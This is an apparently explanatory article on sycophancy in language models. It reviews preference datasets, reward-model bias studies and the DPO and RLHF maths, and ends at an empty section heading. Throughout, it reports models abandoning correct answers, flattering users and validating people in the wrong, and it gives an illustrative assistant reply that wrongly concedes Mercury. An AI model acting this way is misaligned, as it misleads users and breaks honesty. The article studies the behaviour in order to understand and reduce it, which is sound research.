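# Tracing sycophancy in language models to training data and reward signals

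## Sycophancy, preference training and two ways of looking for a cause

A language model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's claim, choice or self-image even though the facts or good judgment call for correction. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers train such assistants partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, and people sometimes favour an answer that agrees with them, so researchers suspected early on that this training was a cause. Showing which data or which reward is responsible has proved much harder.

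Suppose a parent asks an assistant which planet has the shortest day. The assistant answers that it is Jupiter, at just under ten hours. The parent says it is Mercury and that they told their daughter's teacher so in front of the whole class. The assistant replies: "You're right, it's Mercury, sorry about that. You obviously know your astronomy, and it was brave of you to stand up for your daughter."

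That reply goes wrong in three ways, which researchers measure separately. Changing the answer from Jupiter to Mercury is *sycophantic agreement*, which means giving up a correct answer to agree with the user. It is the easiest kind to count. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) take 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. They object to its answers in eleven wordings, some blunter than others, and record how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

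The compliment about astronomy is *flattery*. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as praise beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. For example, warm praise for solving a simple sum suits a five-year-old but looks absurd when the user is an engineer. An assistant can flatter users while disagreeing with them, or agree without praising them.

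Approving of the scene at school is *social sycophancy*, the excessive protection of the user's self-image. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) take the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. In one of their examples, someone had hung bags of rubbish on a branch in a park without bins and asked an online forum whether this was wrong. The forum said it was, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable. Across 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault, eight models said the writer was not at fault in 42% of cases on average.

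What a study labels as sycophancy matters because results for one kind may not apply to another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open contradiction of a checkable fact, while only one dealt with subtler deference to the user's supposed competence. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. As a consequence, Ye and colleagues note, Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark built on factual rebuttals but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark of Cheng and colleagues. A dataset that explains Gemini's score on one benchmark may be unrelated to its score on the other.

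### When agreement is right

If the parent had said Jupiter, "You're right" would have been the correct reply. Every measure of sycophancy therefore needs a standard for when agreement is appropriate, and that standard affects what a search for causes can find.

Sycophancy on factual questions can be judged against known answers. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compare the model's answer with the user's claim and with the truth. They count repeating a true claim as genuine agreement and repeating a false one as sycophancy. They keep only questions that the model gets right when nobody has suggested an answer, so that they don't mistake ignorance for deference.

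Most conversation has no set of correct answers to grade a model against. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) give each user claim one of seven validity labels. Among them are valid, unsupported, contested and invalid, with separate labels for matters of faith or value and for private experiences that outsiders can't check. An automated grader then rates the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and records a failure only when the model does not challenge a claim that warrants correction. The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 cases.

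Vennemeyer and colleagues score how much praise a response contains, estimate how much the situation warrants, and count only the excess. More praise is warranted the further a contribution exceeds what one would expect of that person. They acknowledge that this standard is open to dispute. When two schoolteachers, each with more than thirty years in the classroom, labelled responses for excessive praise, their agreement with the researchers' labels was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

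Warmth causes a similar difficulty. *FIGS* (2026) includes the objection that ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flags any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. A researcher who traced such a score back to the training data might find the source of politeness rather than of sycophancy.

Changing an answer can also be right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a changed answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time, even if it turns out to be false, because good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. The study compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt the same answer from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet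 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the reliable source 98% of the time. Some of what looks like resistance to sycophancy is therefore a general tendency to keep an answer even when there is good reason to change it. A change to the training data that makes a model follow users less often may also make it follow reliable sources less often.

### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and sycophancy could enter at any of them. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released its data and intermediate versions along with the finished models, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025).

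In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way, followed by shorter runs on selected material and on long documents. The text includes many examples of people deferring to and flattering one another, so this stage may contribute to sycophancy. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. If those examples apologise and give way whenever a user objects, imitation alone could produce sycophancy.

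The next stage is *preference training*, which uses preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Traditionally, a human rater makes the choice. Another model, or a fixed rule about whose answer wins, can choose instead, as happened for most of the roughly 260,000 pairs used to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model.

One way to use the pairs is to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single pair it is

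$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives a response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x, y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which gives the loss its name, $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that a rater picks $y_w$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training adjusts the reward model most on pairs it scores in the wrong order.

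Much of the difficulty in tracing sycophancy arises because a preference label records which reply a rater chose, but not why. If raters chose replies because they were clear, and those replies also happened to agree with the user, a reward model can fit the labels by scoring clarity, agreement or both.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant itself, called the *policy*, which is a probability distribution over possible responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to a *reference policy*, normally the model after SFT. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

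*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the trade-off between reward and penalty: the best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives a term that depends only on the prompt, plus

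$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is DPO's *implicit reward*. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference policy. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response whose probability has doubled relative to the reference has an implicit reward of about 0.07, and one whose probability has halved has about −0.07. DPO uses this quantity in place of $r_\phi$ in the Bradley–Terry loss. The leftover term cancels because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Anyone with both the trained model and its reference can compute the implicit reward of a sycophantic reply, even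 though there is no reward model to inspect.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the equivalence between the two methods fails when the reference policy leans too strongly towards the rejected response. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference policy. If that policy is a hundred times as likely to give a flattering reply as an honest correction, and a preference pair marks the correction as chosen, training that cuts the ratio to ten lowers the loss, but the model is still ten times as likely to flatter. Preference data can therefore favour correction in every pair and still produce a model that mostly agrees.

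The last stage is *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes as a technique for domains where developers can write prompts with verifiable answers. In mathematics, for instance, a program can compare the model's result with the known one. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a common algorithm that draws a group of responses to each question and rates each response against the others. A program that checks answers this way does not favor responses for agreeing with the user. However, for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also used prompts from domains without verifiable answers, such as general chat, at this stage.

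### Two questions about one behaviour

We can look for the cause of the assistant's answer, "Mercury", in its training or in the finished model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term data attribution for tracing a behaviour to the training examples, comparisons or rewards that produced it, and component attribution for tracing it to the internal quantities that carry it while the model writes its reply.

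*Activations* are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. A *direction* is a vector in the space of those numbers that tracks some trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues compute theirs by averaging the activations over responses that show sycophantic agreement and subtracting the average over responses that do not. Activations that lie further along this vector tend to go with sycophantic replies, and adding the vector to the activations can make such replies more frequent.

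The calculation uses only the finished model and some test dialogues, so it can't show why the model has a direction for sycophantic agreement. The cause could be raters who rewarded agreement, SFT examples full of apologies, or something in the pre-training text, and the subtraction would give the same result in each case. By contrast, a researcher who removes some preference pairs, retrains the model and sees sycophancy fall learns that those pairs mattered, but not what changed inside the network.

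### How strong is the evidence for a source?

The weakest evidence is a *matching pattern*, in which the training data contain something that looks as if it would reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's views, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice from those features. Such a pattern establishes an incentive but does not show that a model trained on the data responded to it, especially when the same data also reward truthfulness.

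An *estimate of influence* goes further by connecting particular examples to a particular result. Ideally, one would leave out one example, train again from the same start and compare the two models, but doing this for each of 260,000 pairs would take 260,000 further training runs. Influence functions use a single trained model to approximate the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to preference labels and estimate how each label changes a reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. The derivation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not have. The estimates also describe effects on the reward model, not on what the finished assistant writes.

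A *retraining test* gives stronger evidence about the cause than either method. The researcher changes the data according to the hypothesis, retrains the model and measures the behaviour. Blank and colleagues did this with a part of Olmo 3's preference data in which a large model had written every chosen response and a much smaller one every rejected response. They started from an SFT model that gave up correct answers about 12% of the time. The rate was 35% after DPO on these pairs, and 0.6% after DPO on the same texts with the labels swapped.

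The labelled pairs caused that difference under that training recipe. We still don't know which property of the pairs was responsible, because every feature that distinguishes the large model's writing from the small one's switched between preferred and rejected at the same time. Tests that delete suspicious examples also need a control that deletes an equal number at random, because a smaller dataset may weaken all the effects of training. Given what Shapira and colleagues found, tests of the retrained model should also include some users who are right.

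## What human raters reward in preference datasets

Preference training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. The simplest explanation for sycophancy is therefore that people tend to choose responses that agree with the user. Three research groups have checked this against real preference data. All three found a usually small preference for agreeable or comforting responses, but they disagree about how much of it is a fault.

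### Recovering the reasons behind a choice

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers compared two replies from an AI assistant. They used the part of the dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful reply. They asked GPT-4 a separate question about each quality, such as which reply was friendlier or more concise, and it could also answer that the two were about the same. Two of the questions were about which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", one covering those the user had stated and the other those the user had only implied.

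Each answer becomes a number $\phi_i$, which is +1 if reply A has more of quality $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression then predicts the rater's choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum of named qualities in place of the difference between two reward scores. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much quality $i$ matters to raters when the replies are otherwise equal. Sharma and colleagues fitted the weights with a Bayesian method. It first assumes that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be negative or positive, then uses the data to find a range of plausible values.

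The regression correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of 1,000 held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data was correct about 72% of the time. Two dozen named qualities therefore predict these choices about as well as a large neural network does, though both are wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which reply raters chose. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression without a sixth of the data, and when they left out one quality at a time, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. But even the strongest predictors changed a reply's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points at most. A reply that matches the user's views and is otherwise equal to its rival would therefore win at most about 56% of the time.

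More truthful replies also won more often, other things being equal, but truthfulness conflicts with matching the user's beliefs when the user is wrong. A reply that tells the parent that Mercury has the shortest day scores +1 for matching the user's belief and −1 for truthfulness. If that reply and an honest correction are otherwise equal, the regression predicts that raters will favour the reply only if matching beliefs has a larger weight than truthfulness.

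The regression can't show whether raters value agreement less when the user is mistaken, because it adds the same bonus for agreement in every case. Testing this would require an extra term, such as $\gamma\,\phi_{\text{agree}}\,w$, where $w$ is 1 if the user is mistaken and 0 otherwise. A clearly negative $\gamma$ would mean that raters reward agreement less when the user is wrong. The questions given to GPT-4 also cover preferences, not just beliefs, so a reply that gives a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe counts as matching the user's views. Some of the measured effect must therefore come from raters who wanted the assistant to do what the user asked.

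### Comforting, hedging and accepting the premise

In *ELEPHANT*, the conference version of their work on social sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored chosen and rejected responses for three ways of pleasing a user besides agreeing with their beliefs. GPT-4o judged whether each response validated the user's emotions, whether it offered suggestions where it could have given clear direction ("indirectness"), and whether it accepted the premise of the question ("framing"). On 150 test responses for each behavior, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators between 83% and 88% of the time.

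They applied the scorers to about 1,400 personal questions from three datasets, PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback, which supplied only 99 of the questions, uses ratings from GPT-4 rather than people. They also scored 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness data that Sharma and colleagues used and half from the separate harmlessness data. Each cell below gives the percentage of chosen responses that showed the behaviour, then the percentage of rejected ones.

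| Data | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | 38 / 33 | 58 / 54 | 18 / 19 |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 5 / 4 | 47 / 41 | 55 / 55 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 4 / 4 | 45 / 51 | 79 / 60 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 6 / 4 | 49 / 31 | 31 / 49 |

For the personal questions, the differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but only 5 and 4 points. Moreover, in PRISM and UltraFeedback, Cheng and colleagues compared the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question, which should make a preference easier to see.

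In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, chosen responses accepted the user's premise far more often than rejected ones did. In the harmlessness part, they accepted it far less often, probably because many were refusals, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. When the two parts are combined, there is no difference. Raters also favoured more direct responses in the helpfulness data and hedged ones in the harmlessness data. A developer who trains on only one part of HH-RLHF therefore gives the model a different incentive from a developer who trains on both.

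The 19-point difference in framing on the helpfulness data is the largest difference towards sycophancy in the table, but it is hard to interpret. The scorer counts every response that works within the user's assumptions, even when those assumptions don't need challenging, as is usually the case when someone asks how to descale a kettle. Raters may have preferred responses that answered the question over responses that quibbled with it.

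Scores for validation have the same weakness. *FIGS* tested deliberately cold replies written to minimize all three ELEPHANT scores. The replies passed as non-sycophantic, but most failed a separate test of whether the user received a fitting amount of validation. A rater who picks the warmer of two responses may be avoiding that coldness rather than favoring flattery, and the percentages in the table can't distinguish between the two.

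### Checking whether the user was right

Neither analysis includes a judgment of whether the user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their Meta study around that judgment. Their grader labels the validity of each claim and rates how far the response agrees, so they can tell whether a response agreed when it should have corrected the user, or pushed back when the user was right.

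The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses. It caught all 131 cases of inappropriate agreement that the humans had found, and its 24 errors were all responses it flagged but they had considered acceptable. Its absolute rates are therefore probably too high, although much of the error should cancel when comparing chosen with rejected responses. The human labels were not fully independent, because the labellers were three of the study's authors and discussed their disagreements before settling their answers. In a second check, the grader matched 92.9% of the final judgments on 99 responses that five experienced annotators had labelled and then reviewed with the authors.

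Bhattacharjee and colleagues took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded examples. Of these, 18,060 came from HH-RLHF and 12,759 from Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users vote between two answers, usually from different models. The other 10,964 came from Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four responses. Pairing each chosen response with each of the three rejected ones gives 32,891 pairs for that dataset.

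The main measure, the win–loss gap, is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column of this table excludes ties. For HH-RLHF, it is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9).

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable response's share of wins, without ties |
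|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

The last column would be 50% in every row if raters were indifferent to agreement. When the two responses differed, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favored agreement to the same degree, and the gap is smaller in Chatbot Arena only because more of its pairs were ties. Raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement. The direction was the same for all three datasets with two other grader models. Even 59% is a modest preference, but it may matter a good deal if later optimization amplifies it.

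These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the two responses. If more complete answers also tend to be more agreeable, some of the 59% reflects a preference for completeness. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response may win because it came from the better model.

### Valid and invalid claims

When users made valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5% in HH-RLHF, +14.2% in Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. Much of the overall preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where agreeing was correct. If raters preferred agreement only when it was correct, the gap would be negative for invalid claims.

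For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was −2.3% in Community Alignment, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement more strongly on these claims than on correct factual ones. Community Alignment's annotators also leaned against agreement with unsupported claims that users made about themselves (−7.7%). The other two datasets had too few examples of that kind to compare.

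The numbers for such narrow categories are less certain than the overall ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, a gap of +23.4% would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. A message also counts as invalid if any of its claims is invalid, and messages averaged more than two claims, so in some of these pairs the raters may have been rewarding agreement with a true claim in the same message.

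Raters' preference for agreement also varied with how open the user seemed to criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was +21.8% when the user was defensive or treated the matter as settled, and +13.4% when the user invited critique. For invalid claims by users who invited critique, it fell to −3.5%, meaning voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. In the same situation, HH-RLHF's raters still preferred the more agreeable response, with a gap of +6.7%.

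The gaps are smaller for clear failures alone. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen response agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 8.8%. The figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. In most of the remaining pairs, either both responses failed or neither did.

Raters also disliked the opposite mistake, in which the assistant challenges a user who is right. In 2.2% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the chosen response made this mistake, while in 6.3% only the rejected response did. That difference is about twice the difference for inappropriate agreement. Raters also disliked this mistake in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but less strongly.

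Raters' aversion to unfair correction is reasonable, but it may lead a model to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. If most users in the data are right, a reward model can fit the labels fairly well by scoring agreement higher in general, without learning to check the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that a dataset with many valid claims may reward validation for the right reason while teaching a broader link between agreement and reward. They examined only the labels and trained no model on them, so their study does not show how far a model would generalise in this way.

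### Why the studies seem to disagree

Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preference judgments probably drive sycophancy in part, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their own results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. The two groups' measurements, which come partly from the same dataset, differ less than these conclusions suggest.

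Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how each study treats ties. The figure of at most 56% in Sharma and colleagues' regression applies to pairs in which one reply matches the user's views better than the other, so it should be compared with the 59% in the last column of the Meta table. Cheng and colleagues report the difference between two percentages, which is unaffected by pairs in which both responses show a behaviour or neither does. Their 5 points for validation correspond to a gap of +5%, within the range of the Meta gaps.

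Ties can also create a false contrast within a single dataset. Excluding ties, Community Alignment's annotators in the United States preferred the more agreeable response about equally often for invalid factual claims (60%) and valid ones (59%). With ties included, the gap was +10.1% for invalid claims and +3.4% for valid ones, because 52% of the pairs about invalid claims were ties, compared with 80% of those about valid claims. Ties were presumably more common for valid claims because most models agree with a user who is plainly right.

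The studies also control for different things. Sharma and colleagues control for truthfulness, friendliness and about twenty other qualities, but do not distinguish agreement with a true belief from agreement with a false one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate true claims from false ones but control for no other quality of the response. Cheng and colleagues control for neither the truth of the user's claim nor other qualities of the response. They measure comfort and tact, which can be excessive even when the user has made no factual claim. None of the three studies shows how often raters choose a response *because* it agrees with a mistaken user. Adding the validity labels to the regression, as the extra term above would, could help answer that question.

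The datasets also contain different mixes of claims. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples in the Meta study involved factual claims, and only 13% involved users' views of themselves. In Community Alignment, the proportions were 59% and 37%. This can explain part of the difference in overall gaps, but not why the datasets differ so widely on invalid moral claims alone. Restricting Community Alignment to English reduced its gap further, to +0.7%, so language doesn't explain why the gap is small.

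### Do people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own?

Another possible reason is that some raters wrote the prompt themselves. A correction can embarrass them but not an outside rater, which suggests the conjecture that they reward agreement more than outside raters do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three datasets may put raters in different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users choosing the answer they like. According to the Meta study, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind, because the project set out to study how values differ.

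Parts of the data fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims, where users would presumably mind a correction most. Its gap also grows with the stakes, from +7.8% when little depends on the claim to +16.3% when a lot does. In HH-RLHF, where the raters were role-playing, the gap falls from +12.5% to +2.9% as the stakes rise. Real users may become more defensive when more is at stake, while crowdworkers become more careful.

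Other results suggest that writing the prompt did not make a large difference. If it did, real users in Chatbot Arena should lean towards agreement more than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who only imagined themselves as the user. The overall gap is instead larger in HH-RLHF, and the two datasets are equal when ties are excluded.

Neither set of results tests the conjecture. The datasets differ in their models, topics and instructions as well as their raters, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not compare pairs by who wrote the prompt. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing it in a separate experiment, in which crowdworkers judged replies to common misconceptions that someone else had stated. They expected the judgments to be more reliable because the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves. But they did not recruit a second group who held the misconceptions, so the experiment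 can't show whether this made the judgments more reliable.

A direct test would show the same two responses, with the same instructions, to the person who wrote the prompt and to several strangers. It would need claims that anyone can check, since on private matters the writer knows things the strangers don't and may choose the agreeable response because it is right. If writers chose the agreeable response more often than strangers did when the claim was false, but not when it was true, the conjecture would have good support. Developers could then weaken the incentive by having strangers rate factual disputes and letting the writers rate matters of taste.

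## What reward models, user ratings and automated judges reward

During reinforcement learning, every response the policy writes needs a score, but human raters never see most of those responses. Developers therefore use a model to stand in for people. It may be a reward model trained on preference pairs, a model that predicts how users of a live product will react, or a language model that grades responses against written criteria. Any of these can reward agreement more or less strongly than the people it stands in for.

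### The reward model behind Claude 2

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness, including comparisons from HH-RLHF, and from another model's judgments of harmlessness.

One experiment used *best-of-N sampling*, in which an assistant generates N responses to a prompt and the one a reward model scores highest is kept. This involves no training, so it isolates which of the assistant's existing responses the reward model scores highly. The researchers drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, then raised N in steps from 1 to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy. *Feedback sycophancy* means judging an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it than when they claim to dislike it. *Answer sycophancy*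 means shifting towards an answer the user suggests. *Mimicry* means repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, such as crediting a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath.

For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model without changing the network. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for an honest response that ignores the user's own opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees.

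The original reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the same model did when prompted with a user's request for honesty. It still reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry compared with no selection. The model apparently had the information it needed to score honest responses higher, but gave that information too little weight by default.

Feedback sycophancy and mimicry both rose as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model with reinforcement learning, whereas mimicry had fallen under best-of-N sampling with the same reward model. The prompts were different, and reinforcement learning can change a model much more than choosing among 32 drafts can, so we can't predict the finished assistant's behaviour from the reward model alone. Sharma and colleagues also looked at an older 52-billion-parameter assistant with its own reward model. Its feedback and answer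 sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy rose in both cases.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum, and asks for a comment. They compared the reward model's scores for three replies: a persuasive one that agrees with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explains the mistake. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but in the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

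These numbers come from a deliberately hard test, in which each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model, while the corrections were not selected this way. A bare correction also contains no explanation, so a reward model that simply scored detailed replies higher would produce much the same 95%. The "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, so some of the 45% may reflect ignorance rather than deference to the user.

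Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Collecting more labels from similar workers would therefore not fully fix the reward model.

In a last test, Sharma and colleagues instructed the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used the reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, the response it picked was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A selector that always picked a truthful response when there was one would have picked a sycophantic response only about 25% of the time. So a truthful response was available for roughly three-quarters of these misconceptions, and in about two-thirds of those cases the reward model picked a sycophantic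 one instead.

### Newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, four of them recent and close to the top of a standard benchmark. They used mathematics and general knowledge questions, and kept only those on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. This excludes errors the model would have made without a suggestion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favoured it. An ideal reward model would have 0% in the middle column below and 100% in the last.

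| Reward model and the model it is built on | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Even the best of the five switched to the user's wrong answer on almost a quarter of the questions it had got right. The DeBERTa model's result looks more like instability than deference, since it abandoned the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it.

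The table also suggests that the bias comes from both the starting model and the reward training, though it covers too few models to show how much each contributes. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and their error rates range from 24% to 43%, a spread the preference data can't explain. The AllenAI model and the middle Skywork model both start from Llama 3.1 8B but had different reward training, and their error rates are 58% and 31%.

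Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from the finished reward models. For each bias they computed a direction $p$, a difference of average activations scaled to length one. They then replaced each response's activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

which deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along $p$. This reduced biases concerning the length of a response and expressions of uncertainty. With user agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. That is what one would expect if the reward models had learned to score agreement higher in general.

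### Are reward models more biased than their training labels?

A reward model can inherit a preference for agreement from its labels or exaggerate a weak preference in them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models for such exaggeration, all trained on an earlier version of the Skywork preference pairs used for the models above. They studied five response features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, by which they meant agreeable wording.

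To study sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it more agreeable, then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that traces of GPT-4o's editing would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and each reward model scored both versions.

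People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The overall rates can be similar despite this disagreement because the reward models and people may choose the agreeable version in different pairs.

Much of that disagreement may be noise in the human votes. The annotator agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that votes were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a majority. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, so there was probably no firm human preference on these pairs for a reward model to match or distort.

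Across the five features together, the study did find that reward models exaggerated patterns in their training data. The features correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12. For example, in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. On the specially constructed pairs, people chose the version with more jargon in only 21% of cases, while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The study did not find the same effect for sycophancy. Agreeable wording had about the same correlation with human choices in the training labels as in the new pairs, and the reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often overall as people did. The paper's general conclusion, that reward models magnify subtle patterns in their data, therefore rests on the other features.

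Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which GPT-4o had made the rejected response more agreeable. With 500 such pairs, the reward models chose agreeable wording 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 22.8 points to a rise of 6.9. The test set of 100 pairs is too small to show whether the extra data had any effect. The models' disagreement with people rose slightly, to 44.4%.

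The two studies' results are compatible, since a reward model's scores can be unaffected by compliments and still favor agreement with a user's wrong answer. Both studies count how often the agreeable response scores higher, whereas *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures the average difference in score, which matters once a model is optimized for that score.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

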